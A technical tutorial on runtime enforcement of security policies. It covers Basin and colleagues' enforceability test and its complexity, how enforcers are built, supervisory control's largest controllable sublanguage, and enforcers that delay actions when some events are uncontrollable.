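Basin's slides note that a policy is more likely to be $(U,O)$-safety when $U$ and $O$ are smaller. Shrinking either can never make a policy lose this property, since a smaller $U$ leaves fewer possible violations and a smaller $O$ gives the enforcer more actions at which it can stop them. This also makes it easy to assume too much. If someone assumes that the server always delivers within three ticks, the delivery rule passes the test, but its enforcer accepts everything, so compliance depends entirely on the assumption.

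The slides also include a proposal for a tool that, when a policy fails, returns the largest trace universe in which the policy would be enforceable. This would help an engineer see which assumption to look for in the case of the rule about repeated failures, but not in the case of the delivery rule, because there the largest such universe contains exactly the traces that comply.

Even a correct assumption about the world doesn't allow the enforcer to act early. Suppose an analysis shows that a second request always makes the delivery late if it arrives while the first is still pending. Once such a request arrives, the server will miss the deadline unless it stops. But the trace still complies at that moment, so the enforcer has to accept the request. An assumption can change the verdict only by ruling out the violating traces themselves. The enforcer could refuse the second request only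 if the policy prohibited it.

An example from Basin and colleagues shows that the details of $U$ matter too. The policy "there is always another tick later" isn't a safety property in the server's universe, because a finite trace that ends in a login doesn't comply but can be repaired by one more tick. If $U$ contains only the infinite traces, the policy becomes a safety property, simply because every remaining trace complies. (This second set isn't a proper trace universe, since it lacks the finite prefixes, so the example concerns safety and not enforceability.)

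### Where the test is too strict or too coarse

A policy that fails the test may still be worth enforcing imperfectly. The definition requires both soundness and transparency, which *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) separates. It calls a policy "enforceable" if some enforcer can keep the system compliant at all times, and "transparently enforceable" if that enforcer also intervenes only when the policy would otherwise be violated. The delivery rule on the server is enforceable, because an enforcer could refuse every request, but it is not transparently enforceable, so it fails Basin and colleagues' test. Failing the test therefore doesn't show whether an enforcer could uphold the policy by interfering with some compliant runs or whether, as with the ban on failures, no amount of blocking can uphold it.

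The test also assumes that the enforcer can only block actions. An enforcer that could make the delivery itself before the fourth tick would meet the deadline. Basin and colleagues leave more powerful enforcers to future work. They think a promising approach for such enforcers is to combine their notion of safety with a related one by Ehlers and Finkbeiner for systems that receive inputs and produce outputs.

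*What Can Be Enforced?* finds, however, that an enforcer cannot enforce any more policies by replacing a proposed action with a different one. Transparency forbids replacing actions in a compliant run, and when an action would break the policy, blocking it is enough. Being able to delay actions does expand the set of enforceable policies, as it did for the edit automaton in the apple market.

Finally, the test assumes that an action is either always controllable or never controllable, whereas a real enforcer may be able to refuse logins only while it is connected to the login server. Basin and colleagues' model partly addresses this by allowing an "action" to be a pair made up of an action and the state of the system. An engineer can then list "login while connected" as controllable and "login while disconnected" as only observable, and test whether the policy can still be enforced when the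 connection is lost. The login rule can't be, because a user could log in too early while the enforcer is disconnected.

Simultaneous actions cause a similar difficulty. Basin and colleagues also describe a version of the model in which several actions can happen at once, and they count the whole group as controllable if at least one action in it is. So if a login and a failure coincide, the enforcer can block both in the model, but in a real system it could refuse only the login and the failure would still happen. An engineer using this version should check any policy whose violations involve a group that mixes controllable and uncontrollable actions.

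In the model, the enforcer can also observe every action in $\Sigma$, even those it can't control. If the server can deliver through a channel the enforcer doesn't monitor, or if a failure goes unreported, the enforcer checks a different trace from the one the system produced. The login rule passes the test, but an enforcer that misses a failure will still admit the next login too early.

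## Running the test by machine and building the enforcer

A policy usually contains infinitely many traces, so a program can't apply the test by checking each one. It has to work from a finite description of the policy, and the difficulty of the test depends on the language used for that description. Basin and colleagues determine how hard the test is for policies described by two kinds of automata and two temporal logics. Where a program can run the test, they also show how to build the enforcer.

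### The test on a finite automaton

A *finite automaton* is like Schneider's security automaton, except that it has finitely many states and only some of them are accepting. A finite trace complies with the policy if it ends in an accepting state. The automaton also has a separate list of states for infinite traces, which comply if they visit states on that list infinitely often. In a *deterministic* automaton, each state has at most one transition for each action, so a trace can lead to only one state.

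Basin and colleagues' automaton for the delivery rule has five states, all accepting. In one, no request is pending, and the other four count the ticks since the oldest pending request.

| State | After a request | After a delivery | After a failure or login | After a tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 ticks | Idle | Idle | Idle |
| 0 ticks | 0 ticks | Idle | 0 ticks | 1 tick |
| 1 tick | 1 tick | Idle | 1 tick | 2 ticks |
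| 2 ticks | 2 ticks | Idle | 2 ticks | 3 ticks |
| 3 ticks | 3 ticks | Idle | 3 ticks | no transition |

The trace universe also needs an automaton. For the server, it has two states, one for traces that end in a tick and one for all others, and it accepts an infinite trace that keeps returning to the tick state. A program can run the two automata side by side as a *product automaton*, whose states are pairs containing one state from each automaton.

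If both automata are deterministic, the test takes four steps:

1. Find every pair that can occur in a possible, compliant trace. If there are none, the policy fails.
2. Check that the policy's state in each of these pairs is accepting, so that a compliant run complies at every step.
3. For each pair, take every only-observable action that the universe allows next, and check that it leads to an accepting state of the policy automaton.
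4. Look for a loop through these pairs that the universe allows to repeat forever but the policy doesn't.

On the server, any action can come next at any moment, so only the policy's states matter. Compliant traces reach all five states, and all are accepting. Failures pass step 3 because they never change the state. The first four states each have a transition for a tick, but the "3 ticks" state has none, so the delivery rule fails there. The shortest trace to that state is a request followed by three ticks, and the fourth tick is the violation. Basin's slides propose that a tool return such a trace as a witness when a policy fails. An engineer can also use the witness as a starting point for a stricter policy, if one would be acceptable.

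The login rule passes the test. Its automaton has one state for each counter value from 0 to 4, and every state has transitions for ticks and failures. The only missing transitions are for logins in states 0 to 3, and the enforcer can block logins.

Step 4 catches policies that a server can break only by running forever. Suppose a policy requires every request to eventually lead to a delivery, but a server that stops before delivering doesn't violate it. Every finite trace then complies, so steps 2 and 3 find no problem. But the server can stay in the "request pending" state while the clock ticks forever, and step 4 finds that loop.

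The work grows roughly with the number of pairs times the number of actions, so a computer can handle large deterministic automata.

### How hard the test can get

The test becomes harder when the policy automaton is *nondeterministic*, meaning a state can have several transitions for the same action. A trace complies if at least one way of following the transitions leads to acceptance. Such an automaton can be much smaller than a deterministic one for the same policy, but a program has to track all the states the automaton might be in. Twenty states can form more than a million different sets.

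Computer scientists group yes-or-no problems by the time or memory an algorithm needs as the input grows. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial memory, which is bounded by a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$, however long it takes. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, such as $2^n$. A problem in one of these classes is *complete* if an algorithm can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time, which makes it at least as hard as any other in the class.

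Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem, and *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2022) calls the existence of one a long-standing open problem. EXPSPACE-complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, and not even a polynomial-memory one, as *Critical Observability for Automata and Petri Nets* (2018) explains. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer for every input.

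Basin and colleagues place the test as follows:

| Description of the policy | Difficulty of the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | PSPACE-complete | The test is as hard as deciding whether an automaton accepts every finite trace. |
| Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete | The automaton for a formula can be exponentially large, but a program can search it while keeping only a small part in memory. |
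| Metric temporal logic, which adds time bounds | EXPSPACE-complete | Replacing time bounds with ticks can make the formula exponentially larger before the search begins. |
| Pushdown automaton, which adds a stack | undecidable | No algorithm can decide whether every pushdown automaton accepts every finite trace. |

The proof for finite automata starts with an arbitrary automaton and adds the empty trace, which has to comply in any case, and every infinite trace to its policy. Every finite trace is then the beginning of some compliant run, so a transparent enforcer can never block anything. The new policy is therefore enforceable only if every finite trace complies. A program that could run the test would also determine whether the original automaton accepts every finite trace, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. The same construction works for pushdown automata, where that problem is undecidable.

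This argument doesn't depend on which actions the enforcer can control, so the test is just as hard in Schneider's setting, where the enforcer can block every action.

These results describe the worst case, so a particular policy may still be easy to test. The difficulty also depends on which condition is being tested. *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* examines a different condition, about what a controller can observe, and proves that checking it is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) even for deterministic automata. Checking it is also undecidable for a simple kind of pushdown automaton.

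### Turning time bounds into ticks

Linear temporal logic describes traces with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The metric version attaches time intervals to these operators. In it, the delivery rule reads:

$$\Box\,(\mathit{request} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 3}(\mathit{deliver} \lor \neg\bigcirc \mathit{true}))$$

The box means "always", and $\Diamond_{\le 3}$ means "at some step within three time units". The last part, $\neg\bigcirc \mathit{true}$, means there is no next step, so a server that stops before the deadline complies.

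Traces in this logic use timestamped steps instead of ticks, and a step may contain no actions. A request at time 0 followed by an empty step at time 4 breaks the rule, and the enforcer can't block the empty step because it contains nothing controllable.

To run the test, Basin and colleagues convert the timestamps back into ticks. A request at time 2 and a delivery at time 5 become two ticks followed by the request, then three more ticks followed by the delivery. If the trace ends there, they add infinitely many ticks, because time continues after the system stops.

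The formula has to change in the same way. Let $D_a$ say that a delivery comes within $a$ time units. The translation replaces it with formulas that have no time bounds:

$$D_0 = \neg \mathit{tick}\ \mathsf{U}\ (\neg \mathit{tick} \land \mathit{deliver})$$

$$D_a = \neg \mathit{tick}\ \mathsf{U}\ \big((\neg \mathit{tick} \land \mathit{deliver}) \lor (\mathit{tick} \land \bigcirc D_{a-1})\big) \quad \text{for } a \ge 1$$

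Here $\mathsf{U}$ means "until" and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step". A delivery within three time units is either a delivery before the next tick, or a tick and then a delivery within two time units. The formula for "within two" unfolds the same way, down to "within zero", which makes four layers.

The computation grows exponentially because Basin and colleagues measure a time bound by its number of binary digits, but the translation needs a layer for every time unit. If the clock counts days, the 30-day deadline for deleting personal data takes 5 binary digits and unfolds into 31 layers. If it counts seconds, the same deadline takes 22 digits and unfolds into 2,592,001 layers. An engineer can therefore greatly reduce the computation the test needs by choosing the coarsest clock the policy allows.

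The program next turns the translated formula into an automaton, which can be exponentially larger again. The number of states can therefore be doubly exponential in the size $n$ of the original formula, $2^{2^{O(n)}}$. The program constructs each state only when the search reaches it, which avoids storing them all and keeps memory use singly exponential. A better translation might help with particular formulas, but since the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, no method can use only polynomial memory for every formula.

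### A policy that needs a stack

A finite automaton can't express the rule that a system must undo all its steps in reverse order after a failure. The system may have performed any number of steps before it fails, and a finite automaton can't store a list of unlimited length.

A *pushdown automaton* can, because it has a stack, a memory where it can add or remove items only at the top. Basin and colleagues' automaton for this rule has two states. In the working state, it adds each action to the stack. A failure moves it to the undoing state, where it accepts only the "undo" action that matches the top item and then removes that item. Once the stack is empty, the system may resume work. It may also fail again, since there is nothing left to undo.

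If the system fails again before undoing everything, the stack isn't empty and the automaton has no transition for the failure. So the policy is enforceable if the enforcer can block failures, but not if it can only observe them.

A short argument was enough to settle whether this policy passes the test, but the test is undecidable for pushdown automata, which means that no single program can answer correctly for all of them. An engineer with a policy of this kind may therefore have to find a proof by hand.

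### The enforcer that the test produces

When a policy written as a formula passes the test, Basin and colleagues build the enforcer from the product of the policy automaton and the universe automaton. The enforcer stores the set of product states that the trace so far could have led to, starting with the initial state. At each intercepted action, it replaces the set with the states that the action can lead to, and drops those from which the automaton accepts no continuation. If the set is empty and the action is controllable, the enforcer halts the system. Otherwise it lets the action go ahead.

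For policies with time bounds, the enforcer also stores the time of the last step. When a new step arrives, the enforcer first advances the set by one tick for each time unit that has passed, then processes the action. Here is such an enforcer for the login rule. The rule's automaton is deterministic, so the set never contains more than one state. The states are the values of the counter, which starts at 4 at time 0.

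| Intercepted step | Ticks to catch up | State after the ticks | State after the action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| failure at time 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | allow |
| request at time 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | allow |
| login at time 12 | 1 | 2 | none | halt |

If the login had come at time 14, two more ticks would have brought the counter to 4, and the enforcer would have allowed the login. If the server keeps running after the enforcer refuses the login, the enforcer has to return to state 2, because the login never happened.

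This enforcer does nothing between steps. When a policy passes the test, the passage of time alone can never violate it, so the enforcer can wait for the next action before it updates the clock.

An only-observable action can't empty the set either, unless the assumptions about the universe are wrong. For example, the earlier rule against repeated failures is enforceable only if every failure follows a login attempt. If the server logs a disk error as a failure, the universe automaton has no transition for it, so the set becomes empty. The enforcer can't block the error, and the set stays empty, so the enforcer halts the server at the next controllable action, even a harmless delivery. An engineer may prefer that the enforcer raise an alarm as soon as an only-observable action empties the set.

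### Later results and tools

Like the conference paper, the 2013 journal version by Basin and colleagues covers the conditions for enforceability, the complexity of the test and the construction of the enforcer. In the conference paper's proofs for automata and linear temporal logic, the trace universe is fixed, so its size doesn't count toward the complexity. The slides for the conference talk give the same complexity classes when the universe is also part of the input.

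The test becomes harder for systems that respond to inputs with outputs. Checking Ehlers and Finkbeiner's related notion of safety is EXPTIME-complete for automata, so it can take exponential time. For linear temporal logic it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it can take doubly exponential time.

Basin and colleagues left three things to future work: more powerful enforcers, tools that build enforcers automatically, and more expressive policy languages, such as those with an unlimited set of actions. A data protection rule needs such a language because it has to connect a deletion request with the particular user and item, and nobody can list all users and items in advance. First-order temporal logic uses variables to make this connection.

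Hublet and colleagues cover both the test and the enforcer in their 2022 work on metric first-order temporal logic. For a broad class of safety policies in this logic, they prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it is equivalent to one in a simpler class, defined by the form of its formulas. A tool can check a formula's form without searching an automaton. But a formula of the wrong form may still be equivalent to one of the right form, so failing this check doesn't prove that a policy is unenforceable. Their enforcer, EnfPoly, handles the policies in the simpler class that a monitor can check, and it outperformed the leading tools of the time in their evaluation.

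In *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues say that poor performance and missing policy features have hindered the adoption of enforcers that can issue commands at any time, and they present a faster algorithm.

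## Replacing an unenforceable policy with a stricter one

When a policy fails the test, an engineer can look for a stricter policy that passes. A policy $P'$ is stricter than $P$ if it permits only some of the traces that $P$ permits. An enforcer for $P'$ is also sound for $P$, because every trace it lets through is in $P'$ and therefore in $P$. But it isn't transparent for $P$, because it blocks traces that comply with $P$ but not with $P'$. The engineer will want the stricter policy that blocks as few of these traces as possible. Supervisory control theory has had a method for finding it since the 1980s.

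### Plants and supervisors

Supervisory control theory covers systems that change through separate events, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) reduced the question of whether a suitable controller exists to finding the largest "controllable" part of a specification.

Their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) explains the model. The *plant* is the uncontrolled system, described by an automaton that generates the set $L$ of all its finite traces. The *supervisor* observes each event and decides which events to enable next. It can disable controllable events at any time but must always leave uncontrollable ones enabled. If the supervisor can observe all events, the uncontrollable ones are only-observable actions in the sense used so far.

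A supervisor specifies in advance which actions may happen next, while an enforcer accepts or refuses each action when it is attempted. This difference in timing doesn't affect which traces are allowed, because a supervisor that enables exactly the actions the enforcer would accept allows the same traces.

Let $K$ be the set of finite traces that the engineer wants to allow, $\overline{K}$ the set of all their prefixes, and $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events. $K$ is *controllable* if

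$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}$$

The left side contains every trace the plant can produce that consists of a prefix from $\overline{K}$ followed by one uncontrollable event. The condition requires all these traces to be in $\overline{K}$ too. Ramadge and Wonham show that some supervisor allows exactly the traces in a nonempty $K$ if and only if $K$ is controllable and contains all its own prefixes.

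For finite traces, this is the same requirement as $(U,O)$-safety, with $L$ as the trace universe and $\Sigma_u$ as the set of only-observable actions. The closure form from Basin and colleagues adds any number of uncontrollable events at once, but repeating the formula's single-event step gives the same result. The delivery rule therefore fails this requirement too, at the fourth tick.

### The largest controllable part

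Suppose $K$ isn't controllable, but two of its subsets are. Their union is also controllable, because any prefix in the union comes from one of the two sets, and an uncontrollable event that follows it leads to another prefix from the same set. The argument works for any number of sets, so the union of all the controllable subsets of $K$ is the largest controllable subset, though it may be empty.

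The theory requires the largest set because a small one is often easy to find. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) point out in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that a supervisor could often meet a specification by disabling every controllable event. They therefore require the supervisor to leave the system as much freedom as the specification allows.

An unenforceable policy doesn't always have a single best stricter replacement. Ramadge and Wonham warn that one may not exist when communication takes time or events can happen simultaneously, and one may also not exist when the supervisor can't observe every event. Policies on infinite traces can cause the same problem. Suppose a user may log in only finitely many times. An enforcer can't enforce exactly this rule by blocking logins, because no single login violates it. It can enforce a limit of 10 logins, 1,000, or any other number,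 but there is always a higher, less strict limit that it could enforce instead, so the policy has no largest enforceable part. This can't happen if the original policy is a safety property.

### Deleting states backwards

For a safety property described by a finite automaton, a program can find the largest enforceable part by working backwards from the violations. It uses a deterministic product automaton like the one in the test, with an added "violated" state that the system enters when it breaks the policy. The program then does the following:

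1. Delete every state that violates the policy.
2. Delete every state from which an only-observable action leads to a deleted state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing more.

If the initial state has been deleted, blocking cannot enforce any stricter policy. Otherwise, the remaining states describe the new policy, and its enforcer blocks every controllable action that leads to a deleted state.

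The algorithm deletes each state from which only-observable actions alone can lead to a violation. The enforcer must keep the system out of these states because it may have no chance to intervene once the system is in one. From a remaining state, only-observable actions lead only to other remaining states, so the enforcer can always wait for the next controllable action. The algorithm therefore deletes exactly the states it must, so the result is the largest enforceable part.

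Each repetition deletes at least one state or ends the search, so the algorithm always finishes. Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* describes the general computation as applying one operation repeatedly until the result stops changing. If the plant has $m$ states and the specification has $n$, this takes at most $mn$ rounds. Tsitsiklis's *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (1987) shows that the problem becomes intractable if the supervisor must also have the fewest possible states.

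Later work uses the same idea in other forms. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) starts from a set of forbidden states and looks for a controlled system that can't reach them, while leaving all uncontrollable transitions unchanged. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) first computes the most permissive supervisor, then narrows it according to softer preferences and uses the result to build enforcers for systems with inputs and outputs.

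### A confidential file in a shared folder

Suppose a policy says that a certain confidential file must not lie in a public folder. The enforcer can block anyone from placing the file in the folder. Another user can make the folder public at any time, and the enforcer can only observe this. The file is either outside or inside the folder, and the folder is either private or public, which gives four states:

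| File | Folder | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside | public | deleted first | This state violates the policy. |
| inside | private | deleted second | The other user can make the folder public. |
| outside | private | stays | Making the folder public leads to a state that stays. |
| outside | public | stays | Only placing the file leads to a violation, and the enforcer can block that. |

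The file is outside the folder in both remaining states, so the enforcer must never let anyone put it in the folder, even while the folder is private.

Under the stricter policy, the enforcer loses transparency because it blocks some runs that comply with the original policy. For example, someone might want to keep the file in the private folder for an hour, during which nobody changes the folder's settings. The enforcer blocks this run at the first step, because if it waited until the other user changed the settings, the violation would already have happened.

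The result also depends on the system's initial state. If the file is already in the private folder when the enforcer starts, the algorithm deletes that state, and blocking can't guarantee anything. Moving the file out before starting the enforcer solves this problem.

### What remains of the delivery rule

The automaton for the delivery rule has an idle state and four states that count the ticks since the oldest pending request. The algorithm first deletes the added "violated" state. It then deletes "3 ticks", because a tick leads from there to "violated". It goes on to delete "2 ticks", "1 tick" and "0 ticks" in that order, because a tick leads from each one to the state just deleted.

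The idle state stays, because ticks and failures don't change it and the enforcer can block requests, which would lead to a deleted state. So the largest part of the delivery rule that blocking can enforce forbids every request, which makes the server useless. With a longer deadline, the algorithm would only take more rounds to reach the same answer.

If clients could send requests without the enforcer's approval, requests would be observable but not controllable. The algorithm would then delete the idle state too, and blocking could not enforce any part of the delivery rule.

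### What a model of the system adds

The algorithm forbids every request because the server's trace universe includes runs in which a delivery never comes. An engineer who knows more about the server may be able to rule out some of those runs.

In the earlier case, a second request to the server makes the delivery late if the first is still pending. If the server always delivers in time when only one request is pending, the plant can't produce a fourth tick after a single request without a delivery. The algorithm therefore keeps the states with one pending request and deletes those with two. An enforcer for the original rule has to accept the second request, but an enforcer for the stricter policy refuses it until the server has delivered on the first.

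Ruling out more traces never makes the enforcer block more of the remaining possible runs, but the guarantee still depends on the analysis being correct.

Supervisory control theory starts from a model of the plant, while runtime enforcement often does without one. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes supervisory control as a way to rebuild a program before deployment. It describes enforcement as generally treating the system as a black box, which suits systems whose internal behavior is unknown in advance. Without a model, an engineer can still run the deletion algorithm by assuming that any action might come next, as in the folder example. The resulting policy is safe but may be stricter than necessary.

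Models can also become too large to use. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, whose combined model has about 10 million states. Keeping rules separate helps. Ramadge and Wonham prove that if each specification contains all its own prefixes, computing the largest controllable part of each and then combining the results gives the same answer as combining the specifications first. The engineer can therefore strengthen two safety rules separately and run their enforcers side by side.

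### Avoiding dead ends

A supervisor must often also ensure that the plant can always reach a state the engineer has marked as a completed task. The definition of enforcement does not include this requirement.

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. They suggest the animals could represent autonomous vehicles in a factory. Each door admits only the cat or only the mouse. The supervisor can close every door except one, which the cat uses to go between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never be in the same room and must always be able to return to their starting rooms.

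Deleting violations removes the five states in which the cat and mouse share a room. It also removes the states in which one animal is in room 1 and the other is in room 3, because the supervisor can't stop the cat from using the door between those rooms.

Suppose the cat is in room 0 and the mouse is in room 3. No uncontrollable event can bring them together, so the deletion algorithm keeps this state. But the cat's exits lead to rooms 1 and 3, and the mouse's only exit leads to room 0. Each of these moves ends in a deleted state, so the supervisor would have to close all three doors, and neither animal could ever move again. The supervisor has to avoid this state as well. Uncontrollable events may lead from other states into the deleted dead ends, so the program has to alternate between the two kinds of deletion until neither removes any more states.

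In the finished solution, when the cat leaves its starting room, the supervisor confines the mouse to its own, and vice versa.

If an enforcer only had to keep the animals apart, it could let them get stuck, because a run that stops without a violation complies with the policy. An engineer who strengthens a policy should therefore check the states the stricter policy still allows for dead ends, especially if the system has to keep working after the enforcer refuses an action.

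### Rebuilding the system or running an enforcer

An engineer can apply the stricter policy either by rebuilding the system in advance without the transitions the policy forbids, or by running an enforcer that suppresses the corresponding actions. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues prove in *Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement* that, for safety properties, both approaches can produce the same visible traces. Their proof assumes that every action is controllable, although they say that enforcement models could easily distinguish uncontrollable actions too.

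The two approaches still differ inside the system. In Aceto and colleagues' model, a system with a suppression enforcer still performs the forbidden action, and the enforcer only hides its effect from outside. A rebuilt system can't perform the action at all. They therefore consider rebuilding better for rules about internal behavior, such as locking a shared resource before using it, and suppression better for rules about what the system sends out.

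### When some stricter policy exists

Khoury and Hallé arrive at stricter policies by relaxing transparency. They consider an enforcer that may drop actions even from compliant runs, in a system where some actions are suppressible and the rest are only observable. They prove that such an enforcer can uphold a policy exactly when the policy contains a safety property that the enforcer can uphold by cutting runs off at a suppressible action. (They consider only policies that permit the empty trace.)

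So under this looser definition, every policy that suppression can enforce can be enforced through a stricter safety property. The theorem shows when such a property exists, but not how to find the best one. The deletion algorithm finds the best one for safety properties with a finite automaton.

For a safety property, a quick check also determines whether any stricter policy is enforceable. Even an enforcer that blocks every controllable action can't stop the only-observable ones. If some possible sequence of these breaks the policy, blocking can't uphold it. Otherwise, blocking every controllable action works, and the deletion algorithm will find the least restrictive alternative. The delivery rule passes this check, because ticks and failures alone can't break it, but a ban on failures doesn't.

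### When the stricter policy costs too much

A team that needs to keep confidential files in shared folders won't accept a policy that forbids it. It then has three other options.

The team can give the enforcer more control by requiring its permission before the folder becomes public, which makes that action controllable. The enforcer can then allow the file in the private folder and block any attempt to make the folder public while the file is there. The only other action it blocks is placing the file in a folder that is already public, so it is transparent for the original policy.

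The enforcer may also be able to prevent a violation by controlling a different action. In *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024), the supervisor can force some events to pre-empt others. The stricter policy can then allow a state from which an uncontrollable event would lead to a violation, provided the supervisor can force a safe event first. This doesn't help much with the folder, because the enforcer can't predict when the other user will act and would have to remove the file as soon as someone placed it there. Forcing is more promising for deadlines, because the enforcer knows which clock tick will break the rule. Brandin and Wonham (1994), in *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems*, extended controllability and the most permissive supervisor to systems with timing.

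Another option is to justify an assumption that rules out the uncontrollable event. If the folder's permissions let only its owner change the sharing settings, and the owner does so only through the enforcer, the plant no longer contains that event, and the enforcer can let people place the file in the private folder. The team must be sure, however, that the permissions can't change. Suppose an administrator can grant another user the right to share the folder, and the enforcer can only observe this. The grant and the sharing that follows are then two actions that the enforcer can observe but not control, and together they lead from the private folder to a violation. The algorithm therefore again deletes the state with the file inside.

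Finally, the team can change the policy to forbid placing the file in a folder that is public at that moment. Only placing the file can violate this rule, so an enforcer can uphold it without blocking any compliant run. But the new rule is weaker than the original, because it allows the file to stay in a folder that someone later makes public. The enforcer could still raise an alarm when that happens so someone can remove the file quickly, but anyone who opened the folder in the meantime may already have a copy.

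## Delaying actions when others cannot be delayed

An enforcer that can only block actions has to refuse one that comes too early, whereas an enforcer with a memory can hold the action and release it once the policy permits. Edit automata already work this way, but on the assumption that the enforcer can hold every action. In *Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events*, Renard, Falcone and colleagues (2015) work out what changes when some actions have to pass immediately. In a journal version (online 2017, in print 2019), Renard and colleagues revised most of the definitions so that the enforcer releases as much as it safely can.

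### What the enforcer does with each action

The enforcer receives the system's trace as input and produces another trace as output. The policy applies to the output. Some actions are delayable, and the others are only observable. (The two papers call them "controllable" and "uncontrollable".)

When an only-observable action arrives, the enforcer outputs it immediately. When a delayable action arrives, the enforcer adds it to the end of its memory. In both cases, it then releases as many stored actions as it can, oldest first, without ending in an unsafe state.

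The enforcer can't add actions of its own, drop or reorder the ones it has stored, or take back the ones it has released. If it holds a stored action forever, it must also hold every delayable action that arrives later.

### Compliance in place of transparency

Suppose a program is authorized to write to a shared storage device, and another user can lock and unlock the device. The user locks it, the program asks to write, and the user unlocks it. The policy forbids writing while the device is locked, so the enforcer holds the write until after the unlock:

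- Input: authorization, lock, write, unlock
- Output: authorization, lock, unlock, write

The output contains the same actions as the input in a different order. Renard and colleagues start from a strong form of transparency, under which the output must be the longest prefix of the input that satisfies the policy. The output above isn't a prefix of the input, because the enforcer had to let the unlock go ahead of the write. It could neither release the write earlier nor delay the unlock.

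They therefore replace transparency with *compliance*, a condition on the enforcer and not on the policy. Let $\Sigma_c$ be the set of delayable actions and $\Sigma_u$ the set of only-observable ones. Write $E(\sigma)$ for the enforcer's output on input $\sigma$, $\sigma|_{\Sigma_c}$ for the trace that remains when all actions outside $\Sigma_c$ are removed from $\sigma$, and $\preceq$ for "is a prefix of". The enforcer is compliant if, for every input $\sigma$ and every only-observable action $u$:

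$$E(\sigma)|_{\Sigma_c} \preceq \sigma|_{\Sigma_c}, \qquad E(\sigma)|_{\Sigma_u} = \sigma|_{\Sigma_u}, \qquad E(\sigma)\,u \preceq E(\sigma u)$$

The first condition keeps the delayable actions in their original order but allows the enforcer to withhold the most recent ones. The second requires every only-observable action to appear in the output, also in order. The third requires that when $u$ arrives, the enforcer outputs it before anything else, though it may release stored actions right afterwards.

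Compliance allows the enforcer to change runs that satisfy the policy. In the example of the confidential file and the shared folder, an enforcer of this kind would never release the request to place the file, even if the folder stayed private, because no stored action could undo a violation.

### Optimality

An enforcer that never releases anything from its memory satisfies all three conditions, and for some policies it is even sound. Renard and colleagues give an example with one delayable action, *c*, and one only-observable action. The starting state is safe. A single *c* leads to a state where waiting is unsafe, and a second *c* leads to another safe state. An enforcer could hold every *c* and stay in the starting state forever, but a better one holds the first *c* until a second arrives and then releases both together.

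An *optimal* enforcer holds an action only if releasing it would let the environment force a violation. More precisely, if an optimal enforcer $E$ and another compliant enforcer $E'$ have produced the same output so far, and $E'$ outputs more than $E$ when the next action arrives, then there is a sequence of only-observable actions after which the output of $E'$ violates the policy.

The comparison allows for the worst case, however unlikely. As future work, Renard and colleagues suggest an enforcer that takes some risks, perhaps guided by probabilities.

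### States in which the enforcer can wait

What the enforcer can release depends on which states are safe to wait in. The 2015 paper defines a state as safe if it is accepting and every sequence of only-observable actions leads from it to an accepting state. For a safety property, these are the states that remain after the backward deletion algorithm from supervisory control.

This answer is too cautious because it ignores the memory. A state that is unsafe when the memory is empty can be safe when the memory holds a delayed action. Suppose a building's fire doors must open when an alarm sounds and stay closed until then. The enforcer can delay commands to open the doors, but it can only observe alarms. If an alarm sounds while the memory is empty, the enforcer has no command to release and can't repair the violation. But if the enforcer is holding a command that the control program issued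 too early, it can release that command as soon as the alarm sounds.

The journal version defines two sets of states for each possible content $\sigma$ of the memory. $S(\sigma)$ contains the states in which the enforcer can wait. $I(\sigma)$ contains the states it can pass through because it can immediately release the first stored action and go on to a safe state. If $F$ is the set of accepting states, the definitions for an empty memory $\varepsilon$ are:

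$$I(\varepsilon)=\emptyset, \qquad S(\varepsilon)=\{q\in F \mid \text{every sequence over } \Sigma_u \text{ leads from } q \text{ into } F\}$$

For longer memories, the sets build on those for shorter ones:

- $I(a\sigma)$ contains every state from which the action $a$ leads into $S(\sigma)\cup I(\sigma)$.
- $S(\sigma a)$ contains all of $S(\sigma)$, together with the largest set $Y\subseteq F$ such that every only-observable action leads from $Y$ into $Y\cup I(\sigma a)$.

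The states in $S$ must be accepting because the input may end at any time. The states in $I$ don't have to be, because the model assumes that no new action arrives while the enforcer is releasing stored ones. In the fire door example, the state after an unanswered alarm isn't accepting, but it belongs to $I(\text{open})$. The state before the alarm therefore belongs to $S(\text{open})$, although it doesn't belong to $S(\varepsilon)$. If even a moment between the alarm and the opening of the doors counts as a violation, the automaton must encode this, and then no stored command can prevent the violation.

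From a state $q$ with memory $\sigma$, the enforcer may release any sequence in

$$G(q,\sigma)=\{w\preceq\sigma \mid w \text{ leads from } q \text{ into } S(\text{the rest of } \sigma)\}$$

and it always picks the longest. If $G$ contains only the empty sequence, the enforcer waits. If $G$ is empty, the current state isn't safe and no release would make it safe. The enforcer then passes only-observable actions on and holds everything else.

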